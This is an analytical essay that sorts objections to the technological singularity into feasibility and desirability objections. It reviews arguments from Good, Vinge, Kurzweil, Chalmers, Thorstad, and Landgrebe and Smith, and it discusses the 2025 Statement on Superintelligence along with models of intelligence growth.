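# Feasibility and desirability objections to the singularity, and their place in the debate on advanced AI

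## The singularity claim and the two kinds of objection to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines or enhanced people reach intelligence far beyond the human level, and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Most people who expect it think it will happen this century. Some critics argue that it will not happen, or not for a very long time. Others think it might well happen, but that bringing it about would be disastrous or wrong. Writers on the subject have not all meant the same thing by the singularity, so understanding either objection requires a more detailed account of the claim.

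### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument for the singularity. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an **intelligence explosion**, meaning rapid growth in machine intelligence that occurs because each system helps to build a better successor. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing had already written in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

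Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name in a 1983 magazine article and brought it to a much wider audience with a paper for a NASA symposium ten years later. In that paper, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and described four ways this might happen: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users could do so together, a person could do so by being joined closely enough to a computer, or biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He called the event a **singularity** because our old models of the world would fail at that point. John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, but he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind.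 Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and thought that without it there would only be an excess of technical wealth.

Such a mind is a **superintelligence**, a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. "Far" is vague, and Vinge tried to sharpen it. He used "weakly superhuman" for a mind like ours that merely ran much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a difference in kind. As an illustration, he doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed, for the equivalent of a thousand years of dog's life, would produce a single human insight. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), instead defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

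Chalmers also separated Good's explosion from another that people often run together with it, an explosion of speed. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human level take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

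2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and at the end of it, on paper, speed is infinite. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers grants. He thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect that speed and intelligence would go to the limits of what physics allows, and human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. Either explosion could occur without the other. Machines might get faster and no cleverer, or cleverer at a stately pace.

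The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularize the singularity, argued for it on different grounds. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he holds that technology as a whole improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of its first year. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) therefore treats the singularity as a period in which people merge with their machines, the nearly vertical stretch of a curve that began with the first living cells. Kurzweil's curve has no threshold, whereas Good's explosion begins only once a machine is better than its designers at design.

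The difference matters to anyone who wants to object. If computing power stopped its regular doubling tomorrow, Kurzweil's dates would be in doubt, but Good's argument would be largely unaffected. A discovery that smarter machines were hardly any better at designing their successors would instead undermine Good's argument more than Kurzweil's dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who belongs to Good's school, complained about the confusion in an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that the ideas of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good support each other in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of minds smarter than ours, contradicts Vinge, who thought such a future unpredictable. It also contradicts Good, because progress should depart from the old curve once smarter minds are doing the work.

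### The claim in six steps

So "the singularity" is a bundle of statements, and a person may accept some and reject others. It helps to number them.

1. Intelligence far beyond the human is possible.
2. People can build it.
3. It would then improve itself or its successors fast.
4. This will happen within decades.
5. The result would be good, or people can make it good.
6. People should therefore pursue it.

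A **feasibility objection** is an argument against one of steps 1 to 4. Its conclusion is that a singularity is impossible, improbable or far off. A **desirability objection** is an argument against step 5 or step 6. Its conclusion is that a singularity would be bad, or that it would be wrong to bring one about. The division after step 4 is natural, and believers in the singularity make it too. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, ask near the start of their survey, "How likely is this, and what will the consequences be?"

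Chalmers's paper is the most careful defence of the early steps. He set out the argument for steps 1 to 3 as premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. The premises are that there will be artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, that if there is, there will soon be artificial intelligence greater than any human's, and that if there is that, there will soon be superintelligence. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A **defeater** is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, or a decision to stop research towards a singularity because it would be bad. He was much more cautious about step 4 than the enthusiasts, allowing "before long" to mean centuries where they take it to mean decades.

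How fast progress would be in step 3 depends on how much of the work machines can take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs better chip manufacturing as well. New software takes relatively little time to produce because producing it means training new models, whereas new chip factories take a long time to build. A sceptic's objection to step 3 may therefore be strong against one version and weak against another.

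Proponents of the singularity have a record of predictions on step 4. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, in an article he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level machines within three decades, but he gave them better than even odds before 2100. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed. A missed date counts against step 4 but not against the first three steps, though a run of missed dates is a reason to trust the next one less. Vinge was aware of this problem. He quoted the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave specific dates so that nobody could accuse him of the same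 vagueness.

The argument so far does not address whether a singularity would be desirable. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible results, but also an end to the human race. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given six years before his famous paper, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is an early statement of what researchers now call **alignment**, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. The second form of step 5, "people can make it good", is largely a bet that alignment is achievable.

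The same condition appears in the most quoted sentence of Good's 1965 paper, where he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge reprints the proviso. Kurzweil and Chalmers end the quotation just before it, so their version reads like a promise. Good did not oppose step 6, however. His paper opens by asserting that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He thought people should build the machine quickly, though he knew that a good result depended on a condition nobody had yet met.

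Vinge, who named the singularity, shows that someone can accept some of these steps without accepting the others. He accepted the first four but was gloomy about the fifth, so he had a desirability objection to the singularity. Asked how bad the era after humanity could be, he answered "pretty bad", and he counted physical extinction among the possibilities, though perhaps not as the most frightening. He thought the sixth step rather idle, because each advance in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

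Kurzweil at first had less to say about whether the singularity was desirable. According to Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, Yudkowsky used to ask him from the audience at futurist symposia whether the singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. By 2005 he had a partial one. He called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian, expected it to give people power over their own mortality, and acknowledged that it would also make them better able to act on destructive aims.

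### Where the two-part sorting was stated

In the winter of 2009–10, Michael Anissimov sorted the objections into these two kinds in *Criticisms of the Singularity*, the seventh of ten short articles on the singularity that he and Roko Mijic wrote for the magazine *GOOD*. The article says that criticisms "generally fall into two camps: feasibility critiques and desirability critiques".

Anissimov had a stake in the debate. He was media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he helped to organise its yearly Singularity Summit. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. That aim makes sense only if an explosion is a realistic possibility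 and a good outcome is not assured. The institute therefore existed because of a desirability objection, and would have had little to do if a feasibility objection had been sound.

Anissimov listed two feasibility objections, a religious one about man as the image of God and a jibe about the quality of Microsoft Windows. He called them the most common critiques and dismissed each in a few sentences. He gave no evidence that they were the most common, and they were certainly not the best. Sixteen years earlier, Vinge had credited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle with widely respected arguments against thinking machines, but Anissimov's article mentions neither man. It does mention that the philosopher Max More rejected some of the central propositions after careful study, but not which ones or why. Anissimov's desirability objections included the worry that a more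 intelligent species might replace us. He was "very sympathetic" to many objections of this sort, though he thought superintelligence would be hard to avoid and preferred to steer it rather than resist it. His division between feasibility and desirability may still be sound, but it is a poor guide to the strength of the feasibility objections.

The rest of the series leans the same way. In *The Benefits of a Successful Singularity*, Anissimov and Mijic foresee everyone on Earth living at Western standards or better, on the stated assumption that programmers have already made their machines friendly to humans. A critic of step 5 only has to reject that assumption. Anissimov and Mijic close the series with a reading list that includes two works of warning, a book on catastrophic risks by the American judge Richard Posner and the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need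 Us". The list includes no work that mainly argues that a singularity cannot happen.

People drew the distinction well before Anissimov named the camps. In the second part of his paper, titled "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?", Vinge first considers that "maybe it won't happen at all" and then, supposing that it will, how bad it could be. Kurzweil made the same distinction in describing his debates with Joy, who wanted **relinquishment**, a decision not to develop a feasible technology. The two often shared a platform, where organisers cast them as optimist and pessimist and expected a fight. Kurzweil did reject relinquishment, but he reported in 2001 that he usually ended up defending Joy "on the key issue of feasibility". On one panel, a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears, saying that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years off. Kurzweil replied that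 a hundred years was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so it would take about twenty-five.

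## What "it cannot happen" and "it should not happen" each assert

People who say "it cannot happen" may mean that it is a long way off or that nature rules it out, and the two claims need quite different evidence. The Nobel laureate who dismissed Joy's fears was making the first claim. He put self-replicating machines a hundred years away, which concedes that they can be built. "It should not happen" is just as loose. Some people who say it expect a catastrophe, while others resent not being consulted.

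### Grades of "cannot"

The strongest claim is that a superintelligence would break the laws of nature, or even that the idea contradicts itself. A single example would refute such a claim. Human brains are physical objects with human-level intelligence, so a critic who accepts that the mind is physical can hardly argue that nature forbids intelligence of that level. A critic who thinks nature forbids anything much more intelligent has to explain why the limit is so close to the level that humans happened to evolve.

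A more modest claim is that nature permits such a thing but people will never build it. In *If and Then*, an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) calls something **physically possible** if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and **technically possible** if humans can build it. A star, for example, is physically possible but not technically possible. Nordmann complains that people who make promises about nanotechnology often move from physical to technical possibility without argument.

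Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make a claim of this second grade. They hold that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they accept that the brain is physical and call their view a version of strict materialism. They deny only that people can obtain the mathematical models such a machine would need.

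The reply they take most seriously comes from physics. The brain is a finite system governed by physical laws. According to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed, a universal computer can simulate any such system, so it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that even if it holds, running the simulation requires already having the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. On this view, the simulation could be physically possible but permanently beyond our technical ability. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the first edition of their book, thinks that a machine doesn't need to copy the brain so faithfully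 and only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability, by whatever means.

A working system would refute the claim that AGI is beyond human engineering, and a new body of theory would come close to refuting it. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take "a revolution in mathematics" more important than the invention of the calculus. He did not expect one, but his remark concedes that the claim depends on the current state of mathematics. Rapaport noticed the same concession in the book, which says that complex systems such as language do not fit "any known type of mathematical model". To show that AGI is impossible, the argument also needs the premise that no unknown type would fit, and Rapaport finds no proof of it. He concludes that the book shows AGI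 to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, which is a much weaker result. The publisher's description of the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the stronger wording.

Cost or social conditions may also prevent a project that engineers could complete. A critic might say that no one will ever pay for the computers, or that voters will not allow the project. A cheaper method or a rich enough backer would refute the first objection, and a change in public opinion or the law would refute the second.

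The claim that current methods will not produce a singularity is weaker still. In *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017), the political theorist Alan Hamlin distinguishes what is feasible absolutely from what is feasible relative to the knowledge of the time. Space flight in the early twentieth century was feasible in the absolute sense but not in the relative one. To refute a claim about current methods, someone must use those methods to do what the critic said they could not. If a new method succeeded instead, the claim would still be true but would no longer be important.

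Critics sometimes state a claim about particular methods as if it were much broader. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues announced a formal proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning roughly that no procedure could do it in a realistic amount of time. Their theorem covers only learning from examples of human behaviour, so even a sound proof would not rule out other methods. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that it does not rule out learning either.

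The proof supposes a machine that learns from recorded pairs of situations and human responses to produce human-like responses noticeably more often than chance would. Such a machine could also distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts appreciably better than a coin toss. That problem is already known to be intractable, so the proof concludes that no such machine can exist. But the data in the problem may follow any pattern that an efficient program can generate, including scrambled patterns that no machine can learn. Human behaviour has much more structure; human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that, by the same reasoning, no machine could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which machines succeeded in 2012. He does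 not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, but the case shows that finding a flaw in the argument can undermine a mathematical claim of impossibility before anyone has built anything.

The weakest claim is that a singularity will not come within a stated period. A singularity within that period would refute it, and it is the only one of these claims that waiting can confirm. The "Microsoft Windows objection" that Anissimov and Mijic report is partly a claim of this kind. According to the objection, superintelligent robots are unlikely to arrive this century when programmers cannot write a decent operating system. Anissimov and Mijic reply that AI could reach the human level if it one day had an organizing theory, which it lacked at the time. They therefore accepted the objection as a criticism of the methods then in use, but rejected its forecast for the century.

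The stronger claims generally imply the weaker ones. If nature forbids something altogether, nobody will build it by 2050 or with today's methods. Refuting a weaker claim therefore generally refutes the stronger ones too, but showing that brains obey physics answers only the strongest claim.

### Feasibility as a matter of degree

Political philosophers have worked out a more exact account of feasibility, because people so often dismiss a proposed reform as infeasible without saying what they mean. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, propose two tests, one that gives a yes or a no and one that compares. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, states both in terms of probability. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if somebody has an action A available that gives it any chance at all:

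O is feasible if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for some available action A.

How feasible it is depends on its chance given the best action that anyone could take:

degree of feasibility of O = P(O | the best available A).

A **hard constraint** makes the probability zero. Logic and the laws of nature are permanent hard constraints, while a missing technology or an absolute budget limit may be only a temporary one. Lawford-Smith mentions a proposal to put artificial rain clouds over the Sahara, whose feasibility depends on cloud-making technology and the resources required. A **soft constraint** lowers the probability without making it zero. Her main examples are economic systems, political institutions and culture.

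The grades of "cannot" fit this scheme fairly well. A law of nature is a permanent hard constraint, as a permanent limit on engineering would be. The shortcomings of current methods are at most a hard constraint that may disappear. Cost and social resistance are mostly soft constraints. The date matters because Lawford-Smith requires a feasibility claim to name a period, arguing that what people can do later depends on what they do in the meantime.

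The philosopher David Wiens rejects the division between hard and soft constraints. He argues that money, institutions and motivation are finite too, so they also set hard limits. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that such limits were always hard constraints and that many soft ones remain within those limits. Computing also has both kinds, since nobody on Earth could supply more than a certain amount of electricity, and a company may be reluctant to pay for far less than that.

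The yes-or-no test is very easy to pass, since anyone who gives superintelligence one chance in a million has called it feasible. Lawford-Smith concludes that in politics this test should rule out little and that we should rely mostly on degrees of feasibility. The same goes for the singularity. A critic who appeals to nature, or to a permanent limit on engineering, has to defend a probability of zero. Other critics are disputing how likely the singularity is.

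Both tests depend on what would happen if the agent tried, because otherwise mere reluctance would count as inability. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, borrows the example of a lecturer who obviously could dance like a chicken in front of her students but never would. She proposes, roughly, that a person is unwilling rather than unable if some conceivable incentive would move her. The distinction matters for Chalmers's defeaters, which include a decision not to proceed. Someone who forecasts that governments will halt the research is saying that a singularity *will not* happen, but may well believe that it could. For Lawford-Smith, an agent's own reluctance never makes an outcome less feasible for that agent, but other people's reluctance does. A legal ban would therefore be a real constraint on a single laboratory but not much of one on the government that could repeal it.

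According to *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, this emphasis on trying leaves out the obstacles that keep people from trying in the first place. A project that never finds an investor has met such an obstacle. Stemplowska objects that the emphasis on trying also makes some collective actions look absurdly feasible. If everyone on Earth tried to touch their own nose next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed, yet no sensible person would plan on it. By the same reasoning, a worldwide halt to AI research would count as feasible, since each laboratory only has to stop.

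### What "should not" can mean

The most familiar desirability objection, and the one Vinge held, is that the expected outcome is bad. Good evidence that life would probably go well after the singularity would answer this objection.

Such evidence might not answer someone who thinks that the outcome could be good but the risk is too high. Suppose that success would bring a gain G with probability p, and failure a loss L. On a simple reckoning the attempt is a bad bet whenever

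(1 − p) × L > p × G.

If success is 90 per cent likely, the bet is bad when the loss is more than nine times as large as the gain, and a critic worried about human extinction will readily say the loss is that large. To answer this objection, a developer has to reduce the danger, because raising an already optimistic forecast of the benefits will do little.

Many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence reason in this way. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the statement in late 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), includes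 comments from signatories. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expects that advanced AI could help solve major global problems, but wants researchers first to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, says the statement only asks for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

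Some people hold instead that the act is wrong whatever its results. In the debate over technologically enhanced human beings, Nordmann finds a view of this type in Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who appear to base human dignity on a fixed human nature. Jürgen Habermas rejects the idea of a fixed nature and argues that certain technical visions put modern people in contradiction with their understanding of themselves. Neither position depends on results, so good results would not refute it, and an opponent has to answer with a moral argument.

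The statement's demand for public buy-in points to a separate objection, that nobody has the authority to decide for everyone. A person can raise this objection while expecting an excellent outcome. Safety tests do not resolve it, but consent might, although it is hard to say whose consent would be enough. In the institute's poll, which covered only the United States, 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation.

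Finally, a critic may object to the timing or to the people in charge. The "For Now" in the title of a post on the blog thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, is accurate because the statement includes conditions for ending the prohibition. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, likewise says that nobody must release such a technology "until and unless" its developers know that it cannot escape human control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to the builders and their purposes, so a laboratory with different aims might satisfy him. He wants AI tools that help cure diseases, and thinks big technology companies mean something else by superintelligence, including machines that make enormous sums from advertising.

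Some of these objections condemn a future state, such as a world governed by machines, and others condemn the attempt to bring it about. The state can be good or bad however it came about, while the attempt takes place now and has downsides and dangers even if it fails. Lawford-Smith treats the desirability of an outcome and the risk of the actions meant to produce it as separate considerations in a decision, both independent of feasibility. Someone may therefore long for the state but condemn the attempt as too risky. Vinge came close to the reverse, since he dreaded the state but saw little point in forbidding the attempt. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, says that "the pursuit of superintelligence" threatens the foundations of our common humanity. Read literally, her complaint would stand even if every attempt failed. Nordmann also wants ethics to concentrate on the present.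 He prefers to ask why people should accept a particular technological promise now, rather than what the future will bring.

### A test in two questions

A rough test, which none of the writers discussed here has proposed, can help sort particular objections. If the critic would withdraw the objection once somebody produced a working system, it is a feasibility objection. If the critic would withdraw it only on learning that the system was safe and widely wanted, the complaint was about the outcome, the risk, the lack of authority or the timing. A critic who would still object probably thinks the act wrong in itself, or distrusts the people doing it.

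Here is how six sentences fare. The last four come from Hardin's press release.

| Critic | Objection | Withdrawn if the system works? | Withdrawn if it is also safe and widely wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible | Yes | Does not arise |
| Nordmann | Real amplifications of human cognitive ability are not "forthcoming" | Yes | Does not arise |
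| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | "Superintelligence would likely break the very operating system of human civilization" | No | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director | "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" | No | Yes |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Creating such machines is "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary" | No | In part |
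| Stephen Fry, actor | The result would "by definition" be a power that we could not control | No | Hard to say |

The first row is harder than it looks, because the parties may disagree about whether a system works. Landgrebe and Smith do not accept high benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Several models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions without working them out, which is a good reason to distrust a high score. The flawed tests are a weaker reason, since some of them rejected correct answers and so understated the models' ability.

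The standard of success also matters. Rapaport quotes the book's demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, and observes that human drivers are not that reliable either. The first question is useful only when the critic has already said what a working system would have to do. Nordmann's sentence is plainly a feasibility objection, but it has a related weakness. It includes neither a barrier nor a date, so nobody can tell which grade of "cannot" he meant.

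Aguirre's objection is about authority, and proof of safety alone would not remove it. He adds that his institute did ask humanity and that people find the race to superintelligence unacceptable, but the poll covered only Americans. Moore objects in one sentence that the project is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Safety would answer the first objection, and perhaps the second if he considers the project immoral because it is dangerous. It would not answer the second if he means that people have no business making such minds. The third could survive in either case, because he thinks ordinary AI tools can cure diseases and solve practical problems without superintelligent machines.

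Fry is the hardest to place. He concludes that people should not build superintelligence, but his reason is the strongest kind of impossibility claim, that a superintelligence under human control would be a contradiction in terms. Hamlin observes that two things may each be feasible separately but not together, and Fry seems to think this of superintelligence and control. The second question then has no clear answer, because he would deny that a safe system was a superintelligence. The press release, however, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which implies nothing about control. If Fry means only that control would be very difficult, he has an ordinary objection about risk, which evidence of safety could answer. If he means it literally, the statement he signed amounts to a permanent ban, because its first condition could never be met.

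## Arguments that a singularity will not happen

### The image of God and Microsoft Windows

Anissimov named his religious example the Imago Dei objection, after the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. The objection holds that people are sacred, so the idea of building something superior to them is suspect, and that if a superior being were possible, God would have made us that way. Anissimov and Mijic reply that human intelligence is plainly imperfect, that some people have more intellectual shortcomings than others, and that new technology may bring improvements. A believer could accept all of that. Someone who thinks the likeness to God lies in the soul or in moral responsibility can also accept that a machine is better at mathematics. The objection needs the further premise that no created thing can be more intelligent than a human, and chess programs that beat every human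 already count against that premise.

Anissimov and Mijic answer the Microsoft Windows objection, a jibe about bad operating systems, by blaming the software's flaws on too many programmers working without an agreed theory. They say engineers in optics and aerospace cooperate well because tested theories restrict what the final product can be like. Both the objection and the reply now look weaker, because writing good code by hand turned out not to be the main obstacle. Developers train today's leading AI systems on enormous quantities of data rather than writing them line by line, and the systems have become much better even though the field still has nothing like the theory that a lens designer uses.

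Both objections concern whether machines could reach or surpass the human level. Many sceptics now accept that they could, at least for the sake of argument, but doubt proponents' predictions about what would happen afterwards.

### Objections to Chalmers's premises

Chalmers's argument moves from human-level AI to AI that exceeds every human, and from there to superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith reject the starting point, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did before them. Other critics doubt that "general intelligence" is a single thing that a machine could have more or less of. Chalmers notes that another capacity could take the place of intelligence in his argument, as long as having more of it makes a system better at producing successors that have more still. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis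 fails even if machines can approach human intelligence and the concept of general intelligence is sound.

One objection to the step from human-level AI to something greater is that a machine that learns from human work will run out of things to learn near the human level. Thorstad responds similarly to the suggestion that a machine might improve rapidly by absorbing the Library of Congress, pointing out that humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited gains from it. Chess and Go are counterexamples, since programs now play both far better than people. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects the same in formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a machine can generate unlimited practice problems and check its own answers. He is much less confident about other subjects, since even the most powerful models need far more training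 data than people and fail in surprising ways on tasks that people find easy. The premise that AI can go beyond the human level therefore looks good for subjects with checkable answers but remains open for the rest.

There is also a general argument against a ceiling at the human level. In a reply to Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that humans must be close to the stupidest beings that could design something smarter than themselves. People can do science only because the abilities they used for simple tools and social life happened to carry over to it. It would be odd if such a mind were also the best possible scientist.

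Chalmers's argument that greater-than-human AI would lead to superintelligence relies on a **proportionality thesis**, which holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing intelligent systems in the same proportion. If a system that is 10 per cent better can design a successor that is at least 10 per cent better again, the gains compound. The objection is that the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers qualifies the argument with "absent defeaters", which covers a war or a decision not to proceed. If every technical limit also counted as a defeater, the argument would be almost impossible to refute and would predict very little, so the dispute is about whether the gains would hold up.

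### Doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion probably won't happen, without claiming that one is physically impossible. He argues that proponents are predicting extraordinarily fast and prolonged growth, that such a prediction starts with a low probability, and that nobody has produced evidence strong enough to raise it much.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for the singularity that proponents have in mind. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the much faster possibility of **hyperbolic** growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.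 Thorstad cites world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad expects AI to slow down partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer hardware kept doubling, but by 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad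 says a machine might be better at finding ideas, but it would still deplete the supply.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and even if clever machines speed up most of that work, the slowest part will limit the overall pace. Physics is another obstacle, because the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them closer creates heat that the chip cannot easily shed.

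Thorstad's most interesting argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in performance. A survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks proponents to explain what that could mean. He also invites them to produce a plausible measure of performance that does grow exponentially.

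Proponents can now offer such a measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on an index of general capability. Naam reports Epoch's rule of thumb that every five points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. Progress that is linear on Epoch's index is therefore exponential in task length. Chess ratings work similarly, since every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Thorstad's straight lines may therefore be partly a product of the units. But proponents still need to meet his other demand, which is to show that more of whatever they measure makes a system proportionately better at designing AI.

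Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, which he thinks is relatively small, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also objects that Chalmers switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, and Turing's achievement suggests that his design ability was far above average. These are good criticisms of Chalmers's evidence, but they leave open whether the thesis is true.

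Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Several of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe improvements that could well happen. Engineers might simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain so that it runs faster, give a system more to read, or move it to better hardware. Thorstad accepts these possibilities but sees no reason to think that they would continue for long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be all that is missing, or that a system might begin to improve rapidly once its general reasoning becomes good enough. Thorstad regards both suggestions as restatements of the hope that they are meant to support.

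His most damaging criticism concerns the history of computing. Bostrom's case for hyperbolic growth requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises, and as evidence he cites the doubling of computing capacity about every eighteen months. That record would show that each unit of improvement was getting easier if design effort had stayed roughly constant, but design effort rose eighteenfold.

### An equation for the dispute

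One equation captures most of this disagreement. Let I be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^k, with I(0) = 1.

The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent k expresses how much present ability contributes to further improvement. Doubling I multiplies the speed by 2^k, which is about 1.4 for k = 0.5, 2 for k = 1, and about 2.8 for k = 1.5.

| k | Solution | I at t = 1.8 | Time for each doubling |
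|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | I = (1 + t/2)² | about 3.6 | 1.4 times as long as the one before |
| 1 | I = e^t | about 6 | always the same |
| 1.5 | I = (1 − t/2)⁻² | 100 | 0.7 times as long as the one before |

With k = 1.5, the quantity 1/√I falls from 1 at a constant rate of one half per unit of time and reaches zero at t = 2, where I becomes infinite. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit must bring k down before then, but a great deal could happen first. Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the case k = 2. Bostrom's assumptions lead to the same exponent once the machines do all the design work, since an optimization power of I divided by a recalcitrance of 1/I gives I².

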